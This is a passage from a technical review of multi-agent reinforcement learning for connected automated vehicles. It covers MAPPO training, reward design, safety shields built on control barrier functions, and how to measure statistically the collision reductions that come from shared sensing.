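3. The receiver decompresses the grid, shifts it to its own viewpoint and combines it with its own features.
4. A neural network called the actor takes the combined features and the vehicle data, and outputs a probability for each of the five actions.
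5. The CAV takes an action drawn from those probabilities, the simulator moves every vehicle forward, and both CAVs receive the same reward.

None of the five actions steers, so a CAV can avoid a crash only by changing speed.

As Parada and colleagues describe the algorithm, the actor receives only the current frame. One LiDAR frame gives positions but not speeds, so the actor cannot distinguish a parked car from one approaching at 50 km/h. It also has no record of a car that was in view a moment ago. A common remedy is to input several consecutive frames. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes many systems that do this, often with four frames, among about 100 papers on single cars trained in CARLA. Another option is a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory. Designs that build on Parada and colleagues'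 work should add one of these, especially if messages may drop out.

### How MAPPO improves the policy

The training method is multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO). It trains the actor together with a second network, the critic, which estimates the total reward still to come. After each action, the two networks' data give an advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected:

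A = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor and V is the critic's estimate of future reward. Suppose V is 40 as the ego vehicle nears the trees. The vehicle brakes hard and earns a reward of 0.3, and V rises to 41.7. With γ set to 1, the advantage is 0.3 + 41.7 − 40 = +2, so training should make hard braking more likely in that situation. Parada and colleagues used a version that combines such advantage estimates over several steps.

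A few lucky episodes could make hard braking look better than it is, so MAPPO limits how much it learns from one batch of data. It compares the action's probability under the new and old policies, ρ = π_new / π_old, and maximises

L = min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2:

| Action and advantage | Old → new probability | ρ | ρ·A | Clipped ρ × A | L |
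|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard, A = +2 | 20% → 22% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Brake hard, A = +2 | 20% → 30% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed up, A = −3 | 50% → 25% | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Speed up, A = −3 | 50% → 75% | 1.5 | −4.5 | −3.6 | −4.5 |

Raising the probability of hard braking from 20% to 24% increases L to 2.4, and raising it further does not increase L. Cutting the probability of speeding up below 40% also does not increase L. But if an update mistakenly makes speeding up more likely, L falls by the full amount, so training can still correct the error.

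The full objective averages L over all steps and both CAVs. It adds a small bonus for spread-out action probabilities, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. The critic learns by reducing the squared error between its estimates and the rewards that followed.

Clipping matters more with several learners, because each CAV's policy is part of the others' environment. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, advise keeping the clipping parameter ε below 0.2. They also advise reusing each batch of data at most 10 times on hard tasks, whereas single-agent training commonly uses tens of passes. In their tests, more reuse led to worse policies. They suspect this happened because the agents' policies changed too much at once. Their tests used cooperative video games, so these settings are only a starting point for driving.

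### Centralised training, decentralised execution

The critic is used only in training, so it can take in information that no car would have on the road, such as the hidden car's exact position. After training, each CAV drives with its actor alone. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution, and according to Hu and colleagues, it remains the common pattern in cooperative driving.

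The strict form of the method needs no communication after training. Parada and colleagues' CAVs make their own decisions but still depend on each other's messages. If the messages stop, the actor receives inputs that may not have appeared in training.

Amato shows that giving the critic only the true state of the scene can mislead training when agents have an incomplete view. Suppose the ego vehicle slows beside the trees to get a better look. The critic already has the position of any hidden car, so its estimate is the same before and after the look. The lost time makes the advantage slightly negative, and training discourages looking. A critic that also receives the ego vehicle's observation history can give a higher value after the look, because the vehicle can now choose correctly. Parada and colleagues' critic receives the state and the shared features, which is better than the state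 alone, but it has no record of earlier frames.

A centralised critic may have little benefit for two cars. Yu and colleagues compared it with separate critics that each receive only one agent's observations. One test used Hanabi, a card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. Two-player teams averaged about 24 points out of 25 with either kind of critic, while five-player teams scored 23.0 with a centralised critic and 20.8 without. Driving may differ, but these results suggest that a centralised critic matters more as the number of cars grows.

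### What the reward teaches

Written as a formula, Parada and colleagues' reward for each step is

R = −5·r_col + r_speed + 5·r_dest − 0.01·r_step

where the four terms stand for a collision, speed, arrival and the time step. The average total per test episode ranged from about 46 to 68 points at the junction and from 180 to 271 at the blind summit, depending on the method. Collisions and arrivals change the total by only 5 points each, and the step cost removes at most 2 points at the junction and 4 at the summit. Nearly all the rest must come from speed.

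For the CAVs that shared features at the junction, speed supplied about 60 of the 63 reward points, or 0.3 per step over a 200-step episode. The 5-point collision penalty therefore cancels the reward from about 17 steps of ordinary driving. At the summit, it cancels the reward from about 8 steps.

A collision also ends the episode, so a car that crashes halfway loses about 40 points: 5 for the penalty, 5 for not arriving and 30 in speed points it would have earned afterwards. The risk the policy will accept depends on how many points it would lose by waiting. If the time limit cuts the journey short, standing still for 20 steps loses 6 speed points, and the policy gains by accepting up to a 15% risk of a crash to avoid the wait. If the car can make up the distance later, the same wait loses only 0.2 points and the acceptable risk is 0.5%. Parada and colleagues don't give the formula for the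 speed term, so it is hard to tell which case is closer to theirs.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose checking that such rewards score a parked car higher than one that drives well and then crashes halfway. Seven of the nine published driving rewards they could test scored the crash higher. Parada and colleagues' reward appears to fail as well. A parked car loses 2 points over 200 steps, while a car that crashes halfway through the junction scene earns about 30 for speed, loses 1 for time and 5 for the collision, and ends with about 24. To reverse the order, the collision penalty would have to exceed about 31 points at the junction and about 130 at the summit.

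Even that would allow far too much risk. Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before its reward favoured staying parked. None of the nine rewards, one of which was for a racing game, required driving more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. By the same method, the junction reward would need a crash penalty of about 65,000 points to favour driving only if fewer than one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash.

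Some researchers do use penalties of that order. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) deducts 1000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second. A crash at the system's top speed of 6 m/s loses 36,500 points, as many as standing still for over 9,000 steps at 4 points per step. Because the penalty grows with the square of speed, braking just before an unavoidable crash also improves the score. Under Parada and colleagues' fixed penalty, the only such incentive comes from the lost speed points.

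Large collision penalties may also teach the policy never to move, because it crashes often early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as driving improves. Rare, large penalties also make the critic's estimates change sharply near a crash. The system with the squared-speed penalty addresses this by estimating collision penalties separately from the rest of the reward. Constrained training instead limits the collision risk directly, so designers don't have to choose a collision penalty.

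A collision penalty alone also gives a near miss the same score as a wide, safe pass, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Some rewards therefore add a hint, a penalty that grows as time-to-collision falls, so the policy gets feedback before any crash happens. Hints have side effects, though. Rewarding a car for keeping its distance from others, for example, can discourage it from entering a busy junction at all. Knox and colleagues found hints in 13 of 19 papers, and none of the eight of those they studied closely separated the hints from the true goal. Designers should keep the two separate and report a score for each.

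Most designers set the reward weights by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the trained car drove acceptably. This biases comparisons between methods, because the weights suit whichever method the team used while adjusting them.

### Shared rewards and individual rewards

A Dec-POMDP requires one reward for the whole team, so a CAV benefits from letting another go first if that helps overall. But the team also shares penalties. When the ego vehicle brakes correctly and the other CAV hits a third car, MAPPO makes the correct braking a little less likely too. These errors tend to average out over enough episodes, but they slow learning and get worse with more cars.

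One solution is to ask what would have happened if a single car had acted differently. COMA, a method Amato describes, takes the team's score and subtracts the average score the car's policy would have earned if the other cars' actions stayed the same. In this example, suppose the team scores −5 whatever the ego vehicle does. Its advantage is −5 − (−5) = 0, so it is not penalized for braking. The other CAV could have braked and earned the team +5. If its policy chose between going and braking with equal probability, its average is 0 and its advantage for going is −5, so the penalty falls on the car that caused the crash. Researchers rarely use COMA today because newer methods tend to perform better, but the comparison is still useful for checking whether a shared reward is training the right car.

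Individual rewards avoid the problem but can teach selfish driving, such as pushing ahead so that the other CAV has to brake. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, combine the two for cars merging onto a motorway:

R = (1 − λ)·R_self + λ·R_coop

R_self scores the car's own safety, comfort and speed, and R_coop averages the scores of its neighbours. The weight λ rises with the car's trust in a neighbour, which depends on how cooperatively that neighbour has behaved so far. With a trust level of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, λ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so the neighbours' scores make up 60% of the reward. Below the threshold, the reward includes only R_self. This weighting suits traffic that includes uncooperative drivers. However, the safety score depends only on the distance to the vehicle in front, so it would miss a car crossing from the side.

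### Other cars and other roads

MAPPO's small updates make it easier for two CAVs to adapt to each other while both are learning. Some methods instead update the cars one after another, so that each adjusts to the latest version of the others. Amato notes that this approach's theoretical guarantees hold only when every car can observe the full state, which is never the case at a blind junction.

The ordinary cars cause the opposite problem, because their behavior changes too little. In Parada and colleagues' scenes, they follow preset routes and take no actions of their own, so a CAV may learn that nobody ever brakes for it. Pan and colleagues' human drivers do respond, following the standard intelligent driver model, in which the braking term quadruples when the gap ahead halves. These drivers are never distracted, so a CAV trained among them may learn that it can safely cut into a small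 gap. Real traffic includes people who brake, people who don't and people looking at their phones, so training should mix several driver models and include some that react late.

Tests are starting to use more realistic traffic. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) evaluates policies with up to 16 simulated vehicles on maps of a real roundabout and a real junction in Aachen, Germany, and its final stage uses traffic that drones recorded there. Recorded traffic, like scripted traffic, is not enough on its own. It reproduces real human driving, but the recorded cars cannot respond to the CAV if the simulator only replays them.

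A policy can also memorize its training scenes instead of learning to avoid collisions. If it trains on only two scenes, it might learn to slow at a particular point on the road, whatever the other CAV reports. Random starting positions reduce this risk but don't remove it, so a builder should also test the policy at junctions it wasn't trained on. Hu and colleagues warn that trained cars can learn behavior that depends on the reward, the scripted traffic, a fixed number of cars or perfect communication, and that may fail when any of these change. For example, CAVs that always meet in pairs may learn a crossing order that breaks down when a third arrives.

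Recent work tries to broaden training. Hu and colleagues describe one method that introduces junction driving in stages and another that trains on existing data before refining the policy with MAPPO. In *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), connected vehicles drive through a four-way junction in a continuous stream, and those that collide restart from a random entrance with a new speed. The score rises with the number of vehicles that leave the junction over a fixed period and falls with collisions and uncomfortable driving such as hard braking, so it discourages both aggressive driving and never entering the junction. This setup is closer to everyday traffic than a single dangerous encounter, but every learning vehicle in it is connected, which will not be the case on real roads for a long time.

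## Adding a safety check that can override the policy

Training can make collisions rare, but it cannot rule them out. For more protection, engineers add a safety shield, a separate program that predicts the result of each action and blocks or replaces any action it predicts to be unsafe. The shield runs at every step while the car drives, regardless of what the policy has learnt.

### Why penalties and constraints give no guarantee

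A collision penalty only makes dangerous actions less likely. Parada and colleagues' policy picks each action at random, weighted by learned probabilities, and training lowers the probability of a bad action but never to zero. If "speed up" keeps a 0.1% probability at each of the last 20 steps before a blind junction, the car will speed up at least once in about 2% of approaches. A car that always takes the most probable action avoids this, but in an unfamiliar scene its network may rank the wrong action highest.

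Learned policies are weaker on unfamiliar roads. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* trained 30 policies, each on either the Aachen roundabout or the Aachen junction, and tested them on both. With a common reward that penalises collisions and low time-to-collision, cars hit another vehicle or the lane boundary 0.86 times per kilometre on the map they had trained on and 1.27 times on the other. The best of the three rewards cut these rates to 0.05 and 0.59.

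Constrained training replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. It maximises

J_R − λ·(J_C − d)

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost (the number of collisions, for example) and d is the limit on that cost. The multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once it complies. But the limit applies to an average. As *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, an agent can violate a constraint at particular steps and still keep its total cost under the limit. If the limit is one crash in 1,000 trips, a policy could crash every time it met a situation that comes up once in 2,000 trips.

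### Trying other actions, then stopping

The simplest shield checks the policy's choice and looks for a substitute if it fails. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Information-Based Safe And Efficient Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, gave each CAV three actions: keep lane, change left and change right. An action is safe if it keeps the car more than a set distance from its nearest neighbours ahead at every step until the car stops or switches to another action. If the policy's choice fails, the shield tests the other actions. If all three fail, the car makes an emergency stop, which the policy cannot choose.

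The shield also runs during training, so the policy learns from what the car actually did. The reward counts only speed and comfort, so all of the system's collision avoidance comes from the shield.

Han and colleagues compared this system in CARLA with MADDPG, a widely used MARL method, which they trained with a penalty for each collision. In episodes of up to 40,000 time steps, the shielded cars took no unsafe actions at any traffic density. The MADDPG cars took 4,416 in the lightest traffic and 242,976 in the heaviest.

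That comparison tells us little about safety, because "unsafe" here means an action that fails the shield's own test, so a working shield scores zero by construction. The gap between cars is a more useful measure. At one density, the shielded cars stayed at least 18.5 m apart during the first 500 steps, while the MADDPG cars had negative gaps, which means they collided. But 18.5 m is short for a motorway. At 66 mph (106 km/h), the highest average speed in these tests, a car travels about 15 m in a 0.5 s reaction time, which leaves less than 4 m to spare even if the car in front brakes no harder than the one behind.

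Han and colleagues tested the value of sharing only in a demonstration, in which two stationary vehicles blocked the left lane just after a left-hand bend. Without sharing, cars reached them and a queue formed. When a car ahead shared what it could see, a following car moved to the middle lane before the bend. Sharing shortened the queue in this scene, but they give no collision rate with or without it. They also found that traffic moved faster as the proportion of CAVs rose, from 60 mph with none to 66 mph with only CAVs. That result compares their cars with CARLA's standard human-like drivers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

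### A shield that limits how fast the safety margin shrinks

A control barrier function is a number h that measures the safety margin. It is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the distance to the car in front, minus a safe following distance:

h = gap − D_f

D_f = c₁·v + c₂·( v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f) ) + D

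Here v and v_f are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car in front, and a and a_f are their maximum braking rates. The first term covers the reaction time, the second is the difference between the two cars' braking distances, and D is a fixed buffer. A matching formula covers a car behind, which matters when changing lanes.

The barrier condition limits how fast this margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

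In the full version, dh/dt is ∂h/∂t + L_f h + L_g h·u. The first two terms give the change that would happen without the control u (acceleration and steering), and the last gives the effect of u. Because the constant k is positive, the margin h may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. If a car starts with a positive h and always meets the condition, h therefore never becomes negative.

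Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 72 km/h (20 m/s) behind a car doing 54 km/h (15 m/s). Take a reaction time c₁ of 0.5 s, c₂ = 1, a buffer D of 2 m, a braking limit of 6 m/s² for both cars and k = 1 per second. The safe distance is

D_f = 10 + (33.3 − 18.8) + 2 ≈ 26.6 m

Solving the barrier condition for the ego vehicle's acceleration gives the maximum acceleration the shield allows. The last two rows show the same calculation for a stationary car, for which the safe distance is 45.3 m.

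| Car ahead | Gap | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 54 km/h | 40 m | 13.4 m | +2.2 m/s² |
| Holds 54 km/h | 30 m | 3.4 m | −0.4 m/s² |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | 30 m | 3.4 m | −4.3 m/s² |
| Stationary | 60 m | 14.7 m | −1.4 m/s² |
| Stationary | 20 m | −25.3 m | −11.8 m/s² |

At 40 m, the policy may speed up a little. At 30 m, it must brake gently, and if the car in front brakes hard, it must brake hard too. The last two rows show the benefit of shared sensing. If another vehicle reports a stationary car 60 m ahead, light braking is enough to start with. If the ego vehicle first detects it at 20 m, meeting the condition would take about twice the braking the tyres can deliver, and full braking would still end in a crash at about 46 km/h.

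Zhang and colleagues apply the condition to every action on the policy's list: keep speed, change left, change right, brake and three levels of throttle. For each action, the shield searches for the closest control that meets the condition and removes the action if there is none. The policy chooses from the remaining actions. If none remain, the car makes an emergency stop. Unlike Han and colleagues, they combine the shield with a policy trained under a constraint.

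### Switching communication off

Zhang and colleagues ran the tests in CARLA with a radio range of 100 m. Vehicles and roadside units shared positions, speeds and detected objects, and both the policy and the shield used that information. At the junction, three CAVs were crossing when another car ran the red light. In the "highway-hard" scene, five CAVs drove in dense traffic with four ordinary cars and one that suddenly braked hard. They ran each scene with and without communication and recorded the share of runs without a collision.

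| Scene | System | Communication on | Communication off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | With shield | 94% | 44% |
| Junction | Without shield | 20% | 20% |
| Highway-hard | With shield | 78% | 48% |
| Highway-hard | Without shield | 0% | 0% |

In this study, shared data helped the shielded cars but made no difference to the unshielded ones. Every percentage in the results is even, which would fit 50 runs per entry. If so, the drops with the shield are far too large to be chance. But 50 runs would be too few to confirm another finding, that a more elaborate network for processing the shared data raised the junction result from 86% to 94%.

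Sharing may help even without a shield. Parada and colleagues' cars had no shield and had fewer collisions with sharing, whereas the unshielded cars here crashed so often that the tests had little chance of detecting a benefit. The constraint may explain the poor unshielded result. It requires a discounted sum of distances to the nearest vehicle to reach at least 10, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. If distances are in metres, a car that starts 12 m from its nearest neighbour meets the limit at the first step, even if it crashes later.

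The bigger problem is that the drop from 94% to 44% measures only how much the trained system depends on messages, because Zhang and colleagues trained the cars with communication and removed it only in testing. A policy trained without messages might have learnt to approach the junction more slowly and scored well above 44%. A fair test would compare two systems, each trained for the information it will have, but this study did not make that comparison.

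The test also doesn't show whether the shared data helped through the policy or the shield. The policy may have used it to slow down early, or the shield may have had the red-light runner on its list of vehicles sooner. Cutting off messages to the policy and to the shield in separate tests would show which one benefited, and therefore where a builder should spend effort.

### When no safe action is left

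The barrier condition protects a car only while some available control can satisfy it, and whether one exists depends on how the designer defines h. Suppose h were just the gap to a stopped car, and the gap could shrink by up to 20% in each 0.1 s step. A car at 72 km/h covers 2 m per step, so the condition would not require braking until the gap fell to 10 m, but the car needs 33 m to stop. Zhang and colleagues' formula avoids this problem when one car follows another because it includes the braking distance. However, it considers only vehicles ahead and behind, not a car crossing from the side, which may be one reason for the remaining collisions at the junction.

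In November 2026, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* compared shields by attaching them to ten deliberately undertrained policies. Without a shield, the cars collided 1.39 times per kilometre. With five shields that checked only the next step, they still collided between 0.25 and 1.22 times per kilometre, and every one of those collisions followed a step at which no control met the shield's condition. An emergency stop at that point is not guaranteed to prevent a collision.

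The shield proposed in the same work checks further ahead. Each car predicts what would happen if it took an action and every vehicle then braked to a stop along its route, and it accepts the action only if no vehicles would collide. Braking therefore remains a safe fallback at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. If the policy's action fails this check, the shield replaces it with the nearest acceptable one where possible.

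This shield prevented every collision in 60 test runs, on both maps. It fell back on full braking 3.3 times per 1,000 vehicle steps, compared with 65.7 times for a shield that brakes fully whenever the policy's action fails. It needed about 13 ms of computation per 100 ms step. A version that solved one joint problem for all the cars was equally safe but became too slow to run in real time at about 20 vehicles.

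The researchers also replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers at the roundabout with shielded cars. Over 115 km there were no collisions, and the median journey time fell from 12.0 s to 10.3 s. The distance is too short to be strong evidence of safety by itself, since zero collisions in 115 km is compatible with a true rate of one in 40 km. The safety claim depends on the proof, which assumes that every vehicle is a cooperating CAV whose messages arrive reliably and without delay. The recordings also left out pedestrians and cyclists.

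The time saving depends on those assumptions too. Human drivers entered the roundabout ahead of a circulating car 3.9 s away about half the time. For the shielded cars, the equivalent gap was 1.4 s, and in some cases the circulating car had to brake for them. As described earlier, a car that uses its extra information to drive faster leaves less safety margin. If the circulating car has a human driver or its messages are late, 1.4 s may be too little. The shielded cars also drove less smoothly, with about four times as much jerk (rate of change of acceleration) as the human drivers.

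### Policies that come to rely on the shield

If a shield corrects every mistake during training, the policy may not learn to avoid those mistakes itself. For example, if the shield changes both "speed up" and "hold speed" to the same gentle braking, both actions earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the safer one. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) demonstrated this effect with simulated teams of robots in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, where a policy trained behind a shield collided in 98% of episodes once they removed the shield.

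A policy that relies on its shield is a concern for CAVs because a shield that depends on shared data can lose that data mid-journey. One remedy is to penalise the policy whenever the shield corrects it. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* did this while further training undertrained policies behind its shield. No collisions occurred during this training. Afterwards, the policies collided 0.04 times per kilometre with the shield removed, down from 0.89. With the shield on, it changed 6% of their actions, down from 14%.

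Gadipudi and colleagues instead trained the policy to imitate the shield in artificial near-collision states, which the policy would rarely encounter while the shield was working. The resulting policies used only each robot's own sensors and had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. The robots were discs with simple dynamics, so cars on a road would be a harder test.

The barrier condition can also serve as a training reward, with no shield at run time. *Beyond Safety Filtering* penalized each action in proportion to how badly it broke the condition. The correction a shield would have had to make to the trained policies was 1.3% for this reward, 1.9% for a well-tuned reward based on time-to-collision and 10.0% for one based on distance. The barrier reward's main advantage was that it worked across a wide range of settings, while the other two often failed unless carefully tuned.

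Even that advantage may be limited. When two of the same researchers later tested a similar one-step reward at the Aachen sites, it led to only slightly fewer collisions per kilometre than the time-to-collision reward on familiar roads (0.71 against 0.86) and to more on unfamiliar ones (1.61 against 1.27). A barrier reward can make a policy safer, but like any reward, it cannot guarantee safety.

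### Wrong positions and unreported road users

A shield calculates its margin from the positions it receives. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a car runs a red light and an error in its reported position leads a CAV to calculate that their paths will not cross. The CAV drives on and they collide. The paper's system, Safe-RMM, therefore requires the barrier condition to hold for every position and speed within a set error of the reported ones.

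In the worked example with a 30 m gap, allowing for the two cars' combined satellite positioning error of 2.8 m cuts the margin from 3.4 m to 0.6 m. The car must then brake at 1.1 m/s² instead of 0.4 m/s². This extra caution applies even when the reported position is exact. Assuming a smaller error allows gentler braking but leaves the car unprotected whenever the real error is larger than assumed.

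Delay has a similar effect, and engineers can widen the margin to allow for it. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, widened the margin on a simulated highway and also trained their policy with delayed messages. With a fixed delay of two time steps, their system had 2 collisions in tests of 50 episodes, compared with 15 for Safe-RMM, which does not model delay, and 42 for their own system without the shield. When the delay varied between zero and five steps, their system had no collisions.

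The two remaining collisions matter because Smith and colleagues describe the shield as giving formal safety guarantees. The mathematics may be correct, but the guarantee covers only the vehicle model and range of errors the designers assumed. Smith and colleagues also tested shielded policies on small-scale vehicles. Their team, both Zhang teams, and Han and colleagues all include researchers from the University of Connecticut, so shields for CAVs that share sensor data need more testing by independent groups.

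In dense simulated traffic, Smith and colleagues' shield overrode 18.7% of actions without V2V messages and 11.4% with them. The policy apparently chose safe actions earlier when vehicles shared data, though fewer overrides do not necessarily mean fewer collisions.

A shield cannot protect against a road user it has no record of, however large its safety margin. The shields built by Han, Zhang, Smith and their colleagues check only vehicles and obstacles reported by sensors, messages or a map. If trees hide a car and no CAV or roadside unit can detect it, the shield cannot calculate a gap to it and can approve an action that leads to a crash. This probably explains much of the drop when Zhang and colleagues switched communication off, because the shield then had no record of the red-light runner until it came into view.

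A designer could close this gap by making the shield assume that there is a stationary obstacle just outside the area that any sensor covers. With the constants from the worked example, this would limit a car to 43 km/h with 20 m of clear view, or 67 km/h if another vehicle reported that the road was clear for 40 m. A hidden car crossing the ego vehicle's path would require a lower limit. This rule would also provide the careful baseline that the communication test lacked.

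## Measuring in simulation how many collisions sharing prevents

A fair test of shared sensing compares two systems that differ only in the data they receive. Both need the same learning algorithm, reward and amount of training, and each should train with the data it will have in the test. Zhang and colleagues' communication test did not meet that last condition. Most published figures for collisions prevented come from tests with similar flaws, so they mix the effect of sharing with other effects.

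### What to hold constant and what to report

The test should include junctions that the policy did not train on, and report average speed and completed journeys beside the collision rate. Comparing one version of each system may still not be enough, because raising the collision penalty tends to make a policy slower and safer. A car without shared data might therefore match a sharing car's collision rate by driving more slowly. It is more informative to train each system with several penalties and plot collision rate against speed. If the sharing cars collide less at every speed, the benefit comes from the shared data.

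A small test gives stronger evidence when both systems run from the same starting positions. Suppose each system runs 100 episodes, with 10 collisions without sharing and 2 with it. If the two systems faced different episodes and sharing made no real difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 3% of the time. Suppose instead that both faced the same 100 starts, and sharing prevented eight of the ten crashes without causing a new one. If sharing made no real difference, the chance that all eight changed outcomes would favor the same system is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

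*CoSel* (2026) is a good model for measuring how many collisions sharing prevents. It tests five ways of sharing data on the same 85 simulated routes and reports the average difference between them with a confidence interval. It also counts the routes with a collision, which were 32 for the proposed system and 52 to 64 for the others.

The same work shows why testers should check which collisions they are counting. In one type of scenario in its benchmark, a pedestrian runs along the lane behind the car at 3 m/s and reaches any car that slows down. A cautious car could therefore have more collisions than a reckless one. *CoSel* counts impacts from behind separately, so readers can see the problem.

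### A blind junction and a blind summit

Parada and colleagues tested five systems at the junction with the trees and at the blind summit. Three of them appeared earlier: the cars that shared features, the independent cars that did not, and the cars that received every vehicle's exact position. The other two were early-fusion cars, which pooled raw laser points, and a rule-based car, which followed the vehicle in front and slowed when the time-to-collision fell below a threshold.

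| Scene | System | Collisions | Average speed | Arrived safely | Neither crashed nor arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Rule-based | 25.24% | 40 km/h | 62% | 12% |
| Junction | Independent | 10.43% | 41 km/h | 77% | 13% |
| Junction | Early fusion | 5.12% | 44 km/h | 78% | 16% |
| Junction | Exact positions | 4.87% | 48 km/h | 89% | 6% |
| Junction | Shared features | 2.12% | 46 km/h | 85% | 13% |
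| Summit | Rule-based | 17.45% | 60 km/h | 68% | 14% |
| Summit | Independent | 12.15% | 68 km/h | 71% | 17% |
| Summit | Early fusion | 4.24% | 71 km/h | 91% | 5% |
| Summit | Exact positions | 1.91% | 75 km/h | 97% | 1% |
| Summit | Shared features | 3.07% | 71 km/h | 94% | 3% |

The cars that shared features had 80% fewer collisions than the independent cars at the junction and 75% fewer at the summit. The paper's conclusion gives the average reduction as 70%, which is lower than its results imply. The sharing cars were also faster in both scenes, so timid driving cannot explain their lower collision rate. In the summit scene, far more of them also arrived.

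Shared sensing should be compared with a careful driver, and neither baseline is one. A rule that only follows the car in front cannot respond to a car crossing from the side, so its 25% is weak evidence about hand-written rules in general. The independent cars averaged 68 km/h at the blind summit. By the stopping formula, a car at that speed needs about 39 m of clear view, and near the brow of a hill it may well have less.

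As noted earlier, the independent cars also had individual rewards, while the sharing cars had a common one. The common reward might have prevented some collisions between the two CAVs even if they had exchanged nothing. Separating the two effects takes four systems, and Parada and colleagues tested only two of them:

| Junction collisions | Individual rewards | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shared data | 10.43% | Not tested |
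| Shared LiDAR features | Not tested | 2.12% |

If cars with a common reward but no shared data also collided in about 10% of episodes, all of the improvement would be due to sharing. If they collided in 4%, most of it would be due to the reward.

Along with their LiDAR features, the sharing cars sent each other their own position and speed, which a basic safety message already carries. Some of the benefit may therefore come from knowing where the other CAV is. Testing a system that exchanges only these messages would show how much the LiDAR features add, which matters to a builder because sharing the features takes far more resources.

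Parada and colleagues trained and tested their policy in the same two scenes, so their results don't show how it would perform at an unfamiliar junction.

### How much of the gap could be luck

Parada and colleagues write in one place that they averaged 100 test runs and in another that they averaged 1,000. This matters a great deal. If k of n episodes end in a collision, so that p = k/n, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

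( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For 2 collisions in 100 episodes, the interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. The table gives the formula's intervals for three of the junction results, with collision counts rounded to whole numbers.

| System | Reported rate | Interval from 100 episodes | Interval from 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.43% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 8.7% to 12.4% |
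| Exact positions | 4.87% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| Shared features | 2.12% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 1.4% to 3.2% |

The reported rates don't quite fit either number of runs. A hundred episodes can only produce whole percentages and a thousand can only produce tenths of a percent, so 2.12% must be an average over something else, perhaps batches of episodes. The paper's ± values also suggest this. It gives the sharing cars' collision rate as 2.12 ± 4.48, and batches of ten episodes would produce about that much spread. Such a value measures how much the batches varied, not the uncertainty of the average.

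At the junction, cars with shared features unexpectedly did better than cars that had every vehicle's exact position. With 100 episodes, the two intervals overlap so widely that chance could explain the difference. With 1,000 episodes, chance is not enough to explain it, and two other explanations remain.

One explanation is the reward. The exact-position cars drove faster and earned a higher average reward, 68 points against 63, despite colliding more often. As calculated earlier, a crash halfway through the junction scene loses about 40 points, so 2.75 more collisions per 100 episodes lose only about 1.1 points per episode. A policy that accepts those collisions to drive faster can therefore earn more reward overall.

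The other is luck in training. Two networks that learn from the same data with the same reward can end up driving differently, because they start from different random weights and train on different episodes. The early-fusion result may be an example. The raw points contain everything in the features, yet the early-fusion cars collided more often in both scenes. The raw data may have been harder to learn from, or training may have gone less well by chance.

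Hamilton (2021), in *Deep Q Learning with a Multi-Level Vehicle Perception*, measured this kind of variation by training six policies, each from a different random start, with each of two learning algorithms. One algorithm had fewer collisions, and the collision rates of its policies varied only about half as much. Comparing one policy from each algorithm could easily have given a misleading gap.

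More test episodes do not solve this problem, because they only measure one trained network more precisely. Suppose five policies, trained in the same way, collide in 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 6% of episodes. Their average is 2.8%, but with five policies the 95% interval for the training method is roughly 0.4% to 5.2%, however many test episodes each policy runs. Parada and colleagues averaged five training runs for their learning curves, but they don't state how many trained policies their collision rates cover.

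The number of episodes still has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two collision rates p₁ and p₂, each system needs about

n = 7.85 · ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

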